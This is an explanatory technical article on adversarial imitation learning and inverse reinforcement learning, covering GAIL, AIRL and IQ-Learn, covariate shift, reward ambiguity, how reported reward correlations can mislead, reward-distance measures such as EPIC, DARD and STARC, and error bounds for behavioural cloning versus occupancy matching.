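# Covariate shift and reward uncertainty in adversarial imitation and inverse reinforcement learning

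## How imitation learning produces a policy and a reward

In imitation learning, a program learns a task, such as steering a car or choosing a medical treatment, from recordings of an expert performing it. The expert can be a person or another program. Every imitation learning method produces a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. Some also produce a reward function, which scores how well each step serves the expert's presumed goal. Engineers can inspect the reward function or use it to train another program.

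The usual alternative is reinforcement learning, where a program improves by trial and error on a reward that a designer has written. Writing the reward is often the hard part. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention "socially acceptable" behaviour as hard to specify, and warn that a naive specification can produce unintended behaviour. Demonstrations avoid this problem because many people can drive without being able to define good driving.

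*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) places the first imitation learning method in the late 1980s and the attempt to infer rewards in 2000. One early system, ALVINN, was a neural network that steered a modified Chevy van. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1991) describes how it learned to steer in under five minutes from a human driver's reactions. The examples below also use a car in a lane, with illustrative numbers.

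### One car in one lane

The **state** *s* is the car's situation at one moment, here its distance from the lane centre and the angle between its heading and the road. The **action** *a* is the steering angle for the next tenth of a second. A **policy** π(*a*|*s*) gives the probability of each steering angle in each state. The physics of the car and the road, called the dynamics, then determine the next state *s′*.

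A reward *r*(*s*, *a*) assigns a number to each step. Suppose the true reward, which the human driver tries to maximize, is minus the squared distance from the centre in metres, so a car half a metre out gets a reward of −0.25. The learner never sees this reward. The **discount factor** γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, a reward ten seconds away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. The **return** of a drive is the discounted sum of its rewards, and reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

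One more quantity does most of the work in this subject. The **occupancy measure** of a policy is the discounted frequency with which it visits each state-action pair:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(s_t=s\mid\pi)$$

If the human driver spends 2% of the discounted time 30 centimetres right of centre while steering gently left, that state-action pair has occupancy 0.02. The factor 1 − γ makes the occupancies sum to one. Some papers leave it out, which does not change the ratios used later.

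A policy's expected return under any reward is the occupancy-weighted sum of that reward, divided by 1 − γ. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) builds on an earlier theorem that each valid occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy. A learner that reproduces the expert's occupancy measure therefore reproduces the expert's behaviour, except possibly in states with zero occupancy, where the measure gives no information about what the policy would do.

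### Copying actions, or inferring a reward

**Behavioural cloning** (BC) is ordinary supervised learning. It adjusts the policy to maximise the average of log π(*a*|*s*) over the recorded pairs, so that the expert's steering angle becomes the likely one in each recorded state. Training needs neither a simulator nor a real road. In their experiments, Ho and Ermon trained BC on 70% of the pairs and stopped when the error on the other 30% no longer fell, which is standard practice. Because the held-out pairs come from the same expert's drives, a low validation error is evidence of good steering only in the places where the human drives.

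**Inverse reinforcement learning** (IRL) starts from the same recordings and infers a reward under which the driver's behaviour is optimal or nearly so. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) begins by characterising the set of all rewards, rather than a single reward, for which a given policy is optimal.

The methods discussed here grew out of a later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, which picks a reward by solving

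$$\max_r\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[r]-\max_\pi\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]+H(\pi)\big)\Big)$$

Here π_E is the expert's policy, 𝔼 is expected return, and H(π) is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how random its choices are. The inner maximisation finds the best policy for a candidate reward. The outer optimisation adjusts the reward so that the expert compares as well as possible with that policy. Because of the entropy term, the best policy gives a slightly worse action, such as a slightly worse steering angle, slightly less probability. Specifically, π(*a*|*s*) is proportional to exp *Q*(*s*, *a*), where the soft Q-function *Q* is the expected discounted reward plus future entropy after taking action *a* in state *s*.

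IRL is computationally intensive because each candidate reward requires a full reinforcement-learning run. Ho and Ermon proved that doing IRL and then training a policy on the resulting reward is equivalent to finding a policy whose occupancy measure is close to the expert's, where the penalty on the reward determines how closeness is measured. Someone who wants only the policy can therefore skip IRL and match the expert's occupancy measure directly.

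### GAIL, step by step

Ho and Ermon built **generative adversarial imitation learning** (GAIL) on that result. It trains two networks against each other. The policy chooses actions, and the **discriminator** *D*(*s*, *a*) estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the expert. Training repeats four steps.

1. Roll out the policy. The current policy drives for a while, and the algorithm records the states and steering angles.
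2. Train the discriminator on the human's pairs and the policy's pairs together, moving *D* towards 1 on the human's and towards 0 on the policy's.
3. Turn the discriminator's output into a reward. Each pair from the rollout gets a score that rises with *D*.
4. Update the policy by one reinforcement-learning step towards a higher total score. Ho and Ermon used a method that limits how far the policy can move in a single update, because the estimates are noisy.

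GAIL differs from BC at step 4. The policy's score covers the whole drive, so the credit for a steering angle depends on where it takes the car. If the car drifts out of the usual band, the policy scores higher by steering back into it, even though the human never demonstrated the manoeuvre.

The two networks together solve

$$\min_\pi\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[\log D(s,a)]+\mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[\log(1-D(s,a))]-\lambda H(\pi)$$

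where ρ_E is the expert's occupancy measure and λ ≥ 0 sets how strongly the objective favours randomness. (Ho and Ermon label the classes the other way round, with *D* near 1 for the learner. Anyone comparing papers or code has to check this first.)

For a fixed policy the best discriminator follows from a line of calculus. A single pair contributes ρ_E log *D* + ρ_π log(1 − *D*). Setting the derivative with respect to *D* to zero gives

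$$D^*(s,a)=\frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a)+\rho_\pi(s,a)},\qquad \log\frac{D^*}{1-D^*}=\log\frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_\pi(s,a)}$$

The expression on the right is the **logit**, the discriminator's score before it is converted into a probability. Suppose the human's occupancy for "30 centimetres right, steering gently left" is 0.02 and the current policy's is 0.06. Then *D*\* is 0.25 and the logit is about −1.1. The policy does this too often, so the reward discourages it. If the two occupancies were swapped, the logit would be about +1.1. In the labelling used here, Ho and Ermon's reward is −log(1 − *D*), which is always positive and also rises with the ratio ρ_E/ρ_π.

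With the best discriminator, the first two terms of the objective equal, up to constants, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures. This divergence is zero only when the measures are equal, in which case their ratio is 1 and the logit is zero at every pair the two policies visit.

### AIRL and IQ-Learn

GAIL's logit compares the expert with whichever policy happens to be in training, so it changes as the policy changes. **Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning** (AIRL), the method of Fu and colleagues, tries to get something more durable out of the same game. It gives the discriminator a fixed form:

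$$D=\frac{1}{1+\pi(a\mid s)\,e^{-f(s,a,s')}}$$

Its logit is *f* − log π(*a*|*s*). The algorithm already knows π(*a*|*s*), the probability that the current policy takes the action, and the formula subtracts it out. The network then has to learn only *f*, which AIRL splits further:

$$f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$$

The reward term *g* is the part to keep, and the shaping term γ*h*(*s′*) − *h*(*s*) is meant to absorb everything else. Over a drive, the shaping terms cancel between consecutive steps, except for a remainder at the start, so they change the score of individual steps without changing which way of driving scores best. In the lane, *g* should come to measure how well centred the car is, and *h* how good its prospects are. A car half a metre off centre has better prospects if it is heading back than if it is heading for the verge.

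Fu and colleagues prove that *g* equals the true reward up to a constant at the optimum if the dynamics are deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, and the states connect to one another in a suitable way. Under these conditions, *h* likewise equals the value function, which is the expected future return from each state.

**IQ-Learn**, from Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, drops the discriminator altogether. It learns a single soft Q-function and reads both outputs off it. The policy is the graded one from before, proportional to exp *Q*(*s*, *a*). The reward comes from the soft Bellman equation, which states that *Q*(*s*, *a*) equals the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Rearranged for one observed step, that is

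$$r(s,a,s')=Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s'),\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_a\exp Q(s,a)$$

If easing left from half a metre out has a *Q* of 12.0, and the state it leads to has a value of 11.5, the recovered reward for the step is 12.0 − 0.99 × 11.5, or about 0.6. (With continuous steering angles nobody can compute the sum exactly, and Garg and colleagues train a separate policy network to stand in for it.)

To fit *Q*, the algorithm raises the recovered reward on the demonstrations, subtracts the value of the starting states, and penalises large rewards. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, shows that without the penalty this objective reduces to the average log-probability of the expert's actions, which is what BC maximises. So only the penalty can distinguish between candidate rewards that give the same policy.

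### Which of these outputs is a reward?

BC produces only a policy. GAIL is easier to misjudge because its training loop includes a reward. Fu and colleagues call the discriminator unsuitable as a reward, and Kang explains why using the formula above, in which the logit is a ratio of visiting frequencies. An engineer could still freeze the discriminator and train on its logit, but GAIL's theory doesn't support doing so.

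AIRL claims to recover a reward, but the proof requires a reward term that depends on the state alone. For their standard imitation benchmarks, Fu and colleagues used an unrestricted version, whose reward term also depends on the action, because they were not testing transfer there. On a simulated running robot called Half-Cheetah, the unrestricted version scored 1839.8, close to the expert's 1811.2, while the state-only version scored 891.9. The gap was much smaller on the other three tasks. The recovery theorem and the best imitation scores therefore belong to different versions of AIRL, so whether the theorem covers a reward in a results table depends on which version produced it.

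Garg and colleagues make the same claim for IQ-Learn, citing a high correlation between recovered and true rewards. They also prove that their problem has a unique solution when the penalty is strongly convex. Kang objects that the penalty then selects one reward out of many that fit the expert equally well, with no reason to think it is the expert's own. This seems right, and it is consistent with the uniqueness proof, which shows that the optimisation problem has one solution but not that this solution is the true reward. Garg and colleagues also acknowledge that the recovered rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, so they can't simply be carried over to a new environment.

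A good policy does not guarantee that the algorithm has found the expert's reward either. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved that their algorithm's policy performs close to the expert's under that unknown reward, even though the algorithm may never recover it.

### Three separate problems

**Covariate shift in the policy** means that the learner reaches states that differ from those in the demonstrations. Suppose the human driver always stays within 30 centimetres of the centre, and a cloned policy leaves the car pointing half a degree off course. At 30 metres a second, the car drifts sideways by about 26 centimetres every second, so after three seconds it is nearly 80 centimetres from the centre. The policy has no examples from that far out, so it has to extrapolate, and its steering may well make the error worse.

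*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) traces the problem to supervised learning's assumption that the learner's outputs do not affect its future inputs. In driving they do, so errors compound. ALVINN's builders had already noticed that a human driver never strays far from the path, so the network is not trained for situations in which it has strayed. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) still presents this as the basic weakness of learning from a fixed set of demonstrations.

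GAIL's car drives during training and gets low scores when it weaves, so its policy has experience at 80 centimetres. Ho and Ermon write that compounding error "is not an issue" for IRL, because IRL ranks whole trajectories. That is a strong claim, and it can be checked against the error bounds from later work on these methods.

**Covariate shift in the reward** means using the learned reward at states that differ from those it was fitted on. Suppose GAIL has finished and the car keeps its lane well. Neither the human nor any recent version of the policy has been on the hard shoulder, so both occupancies there are zero and the formula for *D*\* gives 0/0. The objective therefore doesn't constrain the discriminator there, and its output depends on how the network happens to extrapolate from the lane to the shoulder. Early rollouts may have visited the shoulder, but each GAIL update uses only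 the current policy's driving, so later updates can change the low scores the discriminator gave those states.

The reward's errors on the shoulder may not affect the finished policy, which never drives there. They matter when an engineer freezes the reward and trains a new policy on it. The new policy explores, and it will learn to drive on the shoulder if the reward there happens to be high. The two kinds of shift can therefore occur separately. A cloned policy can drift even though it has no reward, and a GAIL policy can stay in its lane perfectly while its reward is wrong a few metres to the right.

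**Reward ambiguity** means that several rewards explain the same behaviour equally well, however many demonstrations there are. For example, the true reward, minus the squared distance from the centre, can be altered by adding a shaping bonus γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*), where Φ is −10 times the distance. A step that brings the car from 50 centimetres out to 45 earns −0.25 under the true reward and about +0.30 under the altered one. Over a full drive from that starting point, the bonuses add up to exactly 5 whatever the car does, so the same steering is best under both rewards. Kang restates a general result from econometrics that, with the dynamics and the discount factor fixed, behaviour determines a reward only up to a term of this kind.

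The difference matters when the car changes. Suppose the method has stored the altered reward as a table of states and steering angles, in which "50 centimetres right, five degrees left" has a reward of 0.30. That figure was right because five degrees used to bring the car five centimetres closer to the centre. With a quicker steering rack, the same five degrees sends the car towards the opposite line, but its reward in the table is still 0.30. Fu and colleagues produced the same failure in a simulated maze by moving a wall between training and testing. Most of the learned rewards still favoured the old route, which was now blocked, and only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently.

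In practice, ambiguity is mixed with error from having too few demonstrations. Here, **reward uncertainty** means both together. More recordings of the same driver in the same car can reduce the error but not the ambiguity.

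## How to read a reported correlation with the true reward

Nobody can look up the reward that a human driver is pursuing. In a simulated benchmark the researchers do know the true reward, because a programmer wrote it, and they can compare a learned reward with it directly. The figure they usually publish is the Pearson correlation,

$$\rho(X,Y)=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)}{\sigma_X\,\sigma_Y}$$

where *X* holds the true rewards, *Y* holds the learned rewards for the same steps or episodes, and σ is the standard deviation. The correlation is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line and −1 when they lie on a falling one.

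Garg and colleagues report the correlation between IQ-Learn's learned reward and the true reward on five tasks: 0.99 on CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart), 0.92 on LunarLander (landing a small craft), 0.99 on Hopper (a one-legged robot), 0.86 on Half-Cheetah and 0.67 on the Atari game Pong. On Hopper they also measured GAIL, at 0.90, and SQIL, at 0.72. SQIL is a simpler method that assigns a reward of 1 to the expert's steps and 0 to the learner's. They infer from the Hopper figure that IQ-Learn's reward is almost linear in the true one, but that figure only relates the total learned reward of each episode (one run of the task from start to finish) to its total true reward.

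IQ-Learn's correlation with the true reward was lower in a later measurement. *Reward-free World Models for Online Imitation Learning* (Li, Huang and Su, 2025) introduces IQ-MPC, which trains IQ-Learn's Q-function together with a network that predicts the consequences of actions, and plans with both. The paper compares IQ-MPC with a baseline that runs IQ-Learn with SAC, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for continuous actions. The correlations for IQ-Learn and IQ-MPC were, respectively, 0.49 and 0.88 on Hopper Hop, 0.79 and 0.87 on Cheetah Run, 0.65 and 0.91 on Walker Run, and 0.88 and 0.93 on Quadruped Run.

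The tasks and protocols differ, so this is not a failed replication. Hopper Hop comes from another benchmark suite and has a different reward from Hopper. Li and colleagues used 100 demonstrations per task, while Garg and colleagues used ten for their Hopper figure. Li and colleagues also had less reason to tune a competitor's method than their own. Their plot for Cheetah Run uses five trajectories and seems to compare single steps rather than totals. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap between 0.99 and 0.49. The switch from totals to steps deserves a closer look because adding up rewards can produce a high correlation by itself.

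### Long episodes and short ones

A learned reward's episode totals can correlate almost perfectly with the true totals even if the reward contains no information about the task. In Hopper, an episode ends when the robot falls or after 1,000 steps. Garg and colleagues' expert earns about 3,533 per episode, so the true reward is roughly 3.5 per step. If a learned reward equals 1 at every step, whatever the robot does, each episode's learned total is its length. Four episodes of 200, 450, 700 and 1,000 steps, with true totals of 680, 1,620, 2,450 and 3,500, would then give a correlation of 0.9997. A robot that stood still for 1,000 steps would get the highest possible learned total.

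This may explain IQ-Learn's correlation of 0.99 on Hopper, but that is a conjecture. A random policy earns about 14 there, so if the episodes ranged from poor to good, they must also have ranged from short to long. Also consistent with this, the correlation is only 0.86 on Half-Cheetah, where episodes never end early. But SQIL's correlation on Hopper was no higher than 0.72, so varying episode lengths don't guarantee a high correlation. Garg and colleagues do not say which policies produced the episodes, and the conjecture can't be settled without that information.

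CartPole is a clearer case because its true reward is 1 for every step until the pole falls. This reward doesn't vary between steps, so a per-step correlation is undefined. The reported 0.99 was presumably computed from episode totals. The true total is the length of the episode, so any constant positive learned reward would have a correlation of 1.00.

One way to avoid the problem is to average the rewards in each trajectory instead of adding them, as *FOUNDER* (2025) does in evaluating a method that derives rewards from a pretrained world model. Another is to compare rewards at single steps, but that can hide a different error. If we subtract 5 from Hopper's true reward at every step, the step-by-step correlation with the original is exactly 1. But a typical step now has a reward of −1.5, so the best policy is to fall over at once and end the episode. The correlation between trajectory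 totals would reveal this error, because it would be close to −1.

Pearson correlation ignores a constant offset in the reward by design. Adding a constant to the reward leaves the best policy unchanged if episodes cannot end early, and so does multiplying the reward by a positive number. Scale can still matter in practice. IQ-Learn's policy is proportional to exp *Q*, so retraining on a reward ten times as large gives a much less random policy. An engineer who adds a learned reward to a hand-written fuel penalty also needs the two to be on sensible scales.

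### One wrong value in a thousand

A more serious weakness is that rare errors hardly affect the correlation. Suppose there are 1,000 actions, all weighted equally. Half of them are worth 0 and half are worth 1. The learned reward is exact for 999 actions, but gives one of the worthless actions 1.5. The covariance is 0.2493, the two standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.5007, and so

$$\rho=\frac{0.2493}{0.5\times 0.5007}\approx 0.996$$

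If the learned reward is wrong about one action in a thousand and ranks that action highest, a greedy policy, which picks the action with the highest learned reward, always chooses it and earns 0. Choosing at random would earn 0.5 on average. With a million actions and the same single error, the correlation rises above 0.99999, but the greedy policy still earns 0. Rank correlation, which compares only the order of the values, doesn't help much, because one misplaced action among a thousand barely changes the ranking.

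The example is artificial, but reinforcement learning searches for the highest learned reward, so it tends to find errors of this kind. Scoring a good action too low does less harm. If the learned reward had given 0 to one of the good actions, the policy would have had 499 others to choose from. *FOUNDER* likewise concludes from its experiments that mistaking poor behaviour for good matters far more in policy learning than failing to recognise all the good behaviour. Alongside rank correlation it reports Regret@1, the true reward lost by picking whatever the learned reward ranks highest. In the example with 1,000 actions that loss is 1, the largest possible.

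Li and colleagues observed a less extreme version of the problem. On Cheetah Run, IQ-MPC's estimated rewards scatter more widely where the true reward is high. They suggest that this happens because many rewards make the same trajectories optimal, and the maximum-entropy objective picks the one with the highest entropy. This spreads reward more evenly over the expert's behaviour, which they think leads to higher variance near the expert. They did not test this, and it isn't obvious why a more even reward would also be noisier.

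Whatever its cause, the scatter at high rewards is a problem because a good policy spends most of its time there. Errors would matter more there even if they were the same size everywhere. Suppose the true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the learned reward adds random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The correlation is 0.94 over the whole range but only 0.28 among steps with a true reward above 0.9, which are the steps a nearly finished policy has to choose between. The overall correlation mostly reflects how well the learned reward separates bad steps from good ones, which is an easier task.

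### The same reward on different data

The correlation also depends on which states go into it. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy reward as one that correlates positively with the true reward over the state-action pairs that a chosen base policy visits. Where the base policy never goes, the two rewards can differ by any amount. In the paper's traffic simulator, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes as long as the cars drive roughly as people do. Training policies to maximise the proxy broke the correlation, and the true reward fell below what the base policy had earned. The same happened in simulations of pandemic control and blood-glucose control, and in training a language model from human feedback.

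Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward when training penalises the policy for departing from the base policy's occupancy measure. A higher correlation allows a weaker penalty. A high correlation is therefore useful evidence about policies that stay close to the data on which it was measured.

If the correlation is measured again on the states that the trained policy visits, a negative value is a clear warning, but a positive one does not rule out that the policy is pursuing the proxy at the expense of the true reward. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) compares hand-written proxies with true rewards for policies early in training and for fully trained ones, using 30 rollouts for each correlation. The correlation was lower for the trained policies but still high, and it was negative in only one of the four environments. Even so, the trained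 policies often pursued the proxy at the expense of the true reward.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, measured several rewards in a maze where a point has to move around a wall to reach a goal. They measured each reward on three sets of data, from a random policy, an expert, and a mixture of the two. The table shows their published distances converted back into correlations between episode totals. The last column gives the true return of a new policy trained on each reward; a policy trained on the true reward scored −5.19.

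| Reward | Random data | Expert data | Mixed data | New policy's true return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on true rewards | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | −5.47 |
| Preference comparisons | 1.00 | 0.74 | 1.00 | −5.57 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.88 | −27.3 |
| AIRL, state-action | −0.29 | −0.04 | −0.86 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | −30.4 |

Gleave and colleagues designed Mirage by hand to be misleading. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the wrong side of the wall, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. On the expert's data, Mirage has a correlation of 1.00 with the true reward and the preference-based reward only 0.74, although the preference-based reward trains a far better policy. The expert rarely goes near that spot, so its data can't reveal the difference. The correlations on the mixed data do separate the two good rewards from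 the three bad ones, but Mirage's 0.94 and state-only AIRL's 0.88 would still look respectable if nobody had trained a policy on those rewards.

A learned reward can be wrong on new states without harming the policy trained on it. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a reward fitted to an expert's transitions in a small gridworld. It closely matched the true reward on those transitions but differed significantly on others. Policies trained on it still earned almost the same true returns as policies trained on the true reward, both in the original gridworld and in a second one. In another environment, the same reward would have led to a return of zero. An engineer who knew only that the two rewards agreed on the training data could not have known which outcome to expect.

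### Distances that remove shaping

Comparing rewards one step at a time also counts harmless differences as errors, such as the one between the true reward and its shaped version in the lane. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, studied a task where an agent has to avoid bouncing balls. Their plain Pearson distance between the true reward and a shaped version corresponds to a correlation of only 0.18 on random data, yet policies trained on the shaped version did slightly better than those trained on the true reward.

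Shaping cancels out of episode totals if all episodes start in the same state and end in the same state. If the starting states vary, shaping adds a different amount to each total, and Gleave and colleagues show that the correlation can then take almost any value. In a toy task with a point moving along a line, the episode totals of two equivalent rewards had a correlation of about 0.37.

They proposed the **EPIC** distance (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) to solve this. EPIC first converts each reward into a standard form:

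$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn independently from chosen distributions. The correction adds γ times the average reward for leaving *s′*, subtracts the average reward for leaving *s*, and subtracts a constant. In the lane, the shaping bonus for moving from 50 centimetres out to 45 is 0.545. If the sampled states are 20 centimetres out on average, the average potential Φ is −2. The average bonus for leaving the 50-centimetre state is 0.99 × (−2) + 5 = 3.02. For leaving the 45-centimetre state it is 2.52, or 2.495 after multiplying by γ. The constant is 0.02. The remaining bonus is 0.545 + 2.495 − 3.02 − 0.02 = 0, so the two rewards have the same standard form.

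EPIC then computes the Pearson correlation of the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and turns it into a distance:

$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The EPIC distance between two rewards is 0 when their correlation is 1, and about 0.07 when it is 0.99. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that this distance does not change when a reward is rescaled, shifted by a constant or shaped. On the mixed maze data, EPIC put the two good rewards at 0.03 and 0.06 from the true reward and the three bad ones at 0.40 or more. But EPIC could not make up for poor data. On the expert's data alone, it put Mirage at 0.00005 from the true reward.

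The same dependence appears in the guarantee that Gleave and colleagues prove for finite environments. Let *R* be the true reward, π\* the best policy for it, and π̂ the best policy for the learned reward. The true return *G* lost by using π̂ is limited by

$$G(\pi^*)-G(\hat\pi)\le\frac{16K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}$$

Here ‖*R*‖₂ is the typical size of the true reward. *K* measures how well the data cover the two policies. It must be large enough that, at any given time, neither policy makes any transition more than *K* times as often as it occurs in the data. If the true reward is always +1 or −1, no policy can lose more than 2/(1 − γ), so the bound is informative only when the distance is below 1/(8*K*). This requires a correlation between the standard forms above 0.97 at *K* = 1, the best possible case, and above 0.9997 at *K* = 10. In the example with 1,000 actions,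 the greedy policy always takes an action that makes up a thousandth of the data, so *K* is at least 1,000 and the bound is useless in practice.

EPIC can also be misleading for learned rewards. Its averages pair states at random, so they include steps that no car could make, such as a jump from one edge of the lane to the other in a tenth of a second, and a learned reward has not been trained on such steps. To show the effect, Wulfe and colleagues wrote a reward that was equivalent to the true one on every possible step and pure noise on the impossible ones. Policies trained on it did well, but its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.64. In a task with a robot arm, a reward learned from preferences was slightly closer to the true reward than one learned by regression when EPIC was computed on random data (0.165 against 0.182), but the policy trained on the preference reward earned 32.8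 and the one trained on the regression reward earned 82.3.

Wulfe and colleagues' distance, DARD, draws the next states from a model of the environment's dynamics, which keeps most of the steps realistic. It put the two robot-arm rewards in the right order, but it needs a good model and assumes that the dynamics will stay much the same after training. It also still depends on the data. The preference-based reward was 0.064 from the true one on random data and 0.251 on the expert's. The order of the rewards was the same on both, but the distances mean little unless they come from the same data. DARD works poorly where neighbouring steps have nearly the same reward, as happens with short time steps and a smooth reward, and probably with the car in the lane.

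*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances with stronger guarantees. These distances ignore differences between rewards that come from shaping, and also those that average out over an action's possible outcomes. In finite environments, a STARC distance bounds the worst-case loss from above and below, so a small distance rules out a large loss, and a large distance means that some way of optimising the learned reward will go badly. Skalse and colleagues show that EPIC offers neither guarantee under their definition of loss. But a STARC distance still depends on how much weight someone chooses to give each transition. If the weight on the hard shoulder is tiny, an error there barely changes the distance, and the constant in the guarantee has to be correspondingly large.

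All these distances require the true reward or a trusted substitute. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends them for datasets that contain true rewards, where they remove the need to train a policy. They are useful for judging a method on a benchmark, but an engineer who has only recordings of human driving can't compute them.

### What a report should state

A report should specify whether a correlation was computed over single steps, episode averages, or episode totals. For totals, it should also give the correlation between the true return and episode length. If length alone has a correlation of 0.99 with the true return, a correlation of 0.99 for the learned reward doesn't show that the reward captures anything beyond length.

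A paper that reports the correlation should also name the policies that produced the states. Expert data can show whether the learned reward is right along the expert's path, which may be enough if the reward won't be used for training again. If it will be, the data should also include poor behaviour and detours, and preferably states visited by a policy trained on the learned reward.

The report should give the number of episodes as well as steps. Steps within an episode resemble one another, so 2,500 steps from five episodes carry much less information than 2,500 independent ones. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.90 across five episode totals has a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.99. With 30 episodes, the interval runs from 0.80 to 0.95.

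## How far training in the environment limits a policy's drift

The states a policy reaches depend largely on how it learned. Behavioural cloning (BC) learns only from states on the expert's drives, while generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) also trains in the environment. Theorists compare the two by how fast the loss in return can grow with the length of the task, known as the **horizon**. In the classical worst-case bounds, the loss can grow with the square of the horizon under BC, but only in proportion to the horizon under GAIL. Later work has narrowed the conditions under which BC's loss can grow this fast.

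### How one wrong action can cost a whole drive

Suppose a drive lasts *T* steps and each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. The expert always takes the same action in the same state. On the expert's drives, a cloned policy would choose a different action from the expert with average probability ε per step.

1. Until its first wrong action, the policy visits the same states as the expert, so ε applies. The chance of at least one wrong action in *T* steps is at most *T*ε.
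2. After a wrong action the car may be somewhere the expert never went, where ε gives no information. At worst it loses all the remaining reward, which is at most *T*.
3. The expected loss is therefore at most *T*ε × *T* = *T*²ε.

With *T* = 100 and ε = 0.001, this comes to 10 points out of a possible 100.

*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) proves its lower bounds with a task called Cliff, which shows that the loss can be this large. One wrong action at the start sends the agent over a cliff, and it stays at the bottom until the end of the run. Suppose a cloned policy takes that action with probability 0.1 and makes no other mistakes. Averaged over the 100 steps of an expert run, its error rate is 0.001, which looks excellent on held-out data. But in one run out of ten the agent falls immediately and loses about 100 points, so the average loss is about 10.

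If the policy instead matches the expert's occupancy measure except for a share ε of the time, its average reward per step can differ from the expert's by at most ε, and its total by at most *T*ε, which is 0.1 for the same numbers. The policy that falls one time in ten doesn't meet this condition, because it spends about 10% of its time at the bottom of the cliff, where the expert never is. A discriminator would easily detect this difference. To reduce the mismatch to 0.001, the policy could fall only once in a thousand runs, and its average total reward would then be 0.1 below the expert's.

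The two values of ε measure different things, so the comparison of 10 with 0.1 does not mean GAIL's policy will be a hundred times better. An occupancy mismatch of 0.001 is much harder to achieve than an action error of 0.001. Neither bound predicts the typical loss. For example, a car that steers slightly wrong and corrects itself a moment later loses almost nothing.

### The bounds for BC and GAIL

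With discounted rewards, 1/(1 − γ) replaces *T*, and it equals 100 at γ = 0.99. *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2019) traces how errors in actions lead to a loss in return. It measures differences by total variation, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

If the learner's and expert's action probabilities differ by ε on average over the expert's states, their occupancy measures can differ by up to ε/(1 − γ), because each different action can lead to a different next state. If the occupancy measures differ by η, the returns can differ by up to 2*R*η/(1 − γ), where *R* is the largest reward in absolute value. BC controls only the action probabilities, so both factors apply:

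$$|V_{\pi_E}-V_{\pi}|\le\frac{2R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon$$

GAIL works on the occupancy measure directly, which removes one factor of 1/(1 − γ) from the bound on the loss. At γ = 0.99 and *R* = 1, where the largest possible loss is 200, a difference of 0.001 allows a loss of 20 if it is measured in actions and 0.2 if it is measured in occupancy.

Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, restate the bounds in terms of the divergence each method minimises. If BC's average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the expert is ε, the loss is at most 2√2 *R*√ε/(1 − γ)². If GAIL's Jensen–Shannon divergence is ε, the loss is at most a constant times √ε/(1 − γ). They give an example in which BC's squared term is unavoidable, but add that the result does not make GAIL better than BC overall. Ho and Ermon's remark that compounding error is not an issue for IRL is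 too strong, because the loss can still grow with the horizon and the linear bound helps only if training has brought the occupancy measures close together.

*Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022) reviews what *N* demonstrations guarantee in a task with |*S*| states and *T* steps. The worst-case loss is of order |*S*|*T*²/*N* for behavioral cloning (BC) and *T*√(|*S*|/*N*) for an adversarial method that matches occupancies by total variation. Neither loss can exceed *T*. The table applies these formulas, without their constants, to a task with 10 states and 100 steps.

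| Demonstrations | BC | Adversarial method |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

The adversarial method has a better guarantee than BC for moderate amounts of data, but a worse one for very large amounts. With few demonstrations, neither guarantee is useful. Yet adversarial methods can nearly match the expert on 1,000-step simulated walking tasks after a single demonstration, so the worst-case analysis must omit something relevant.

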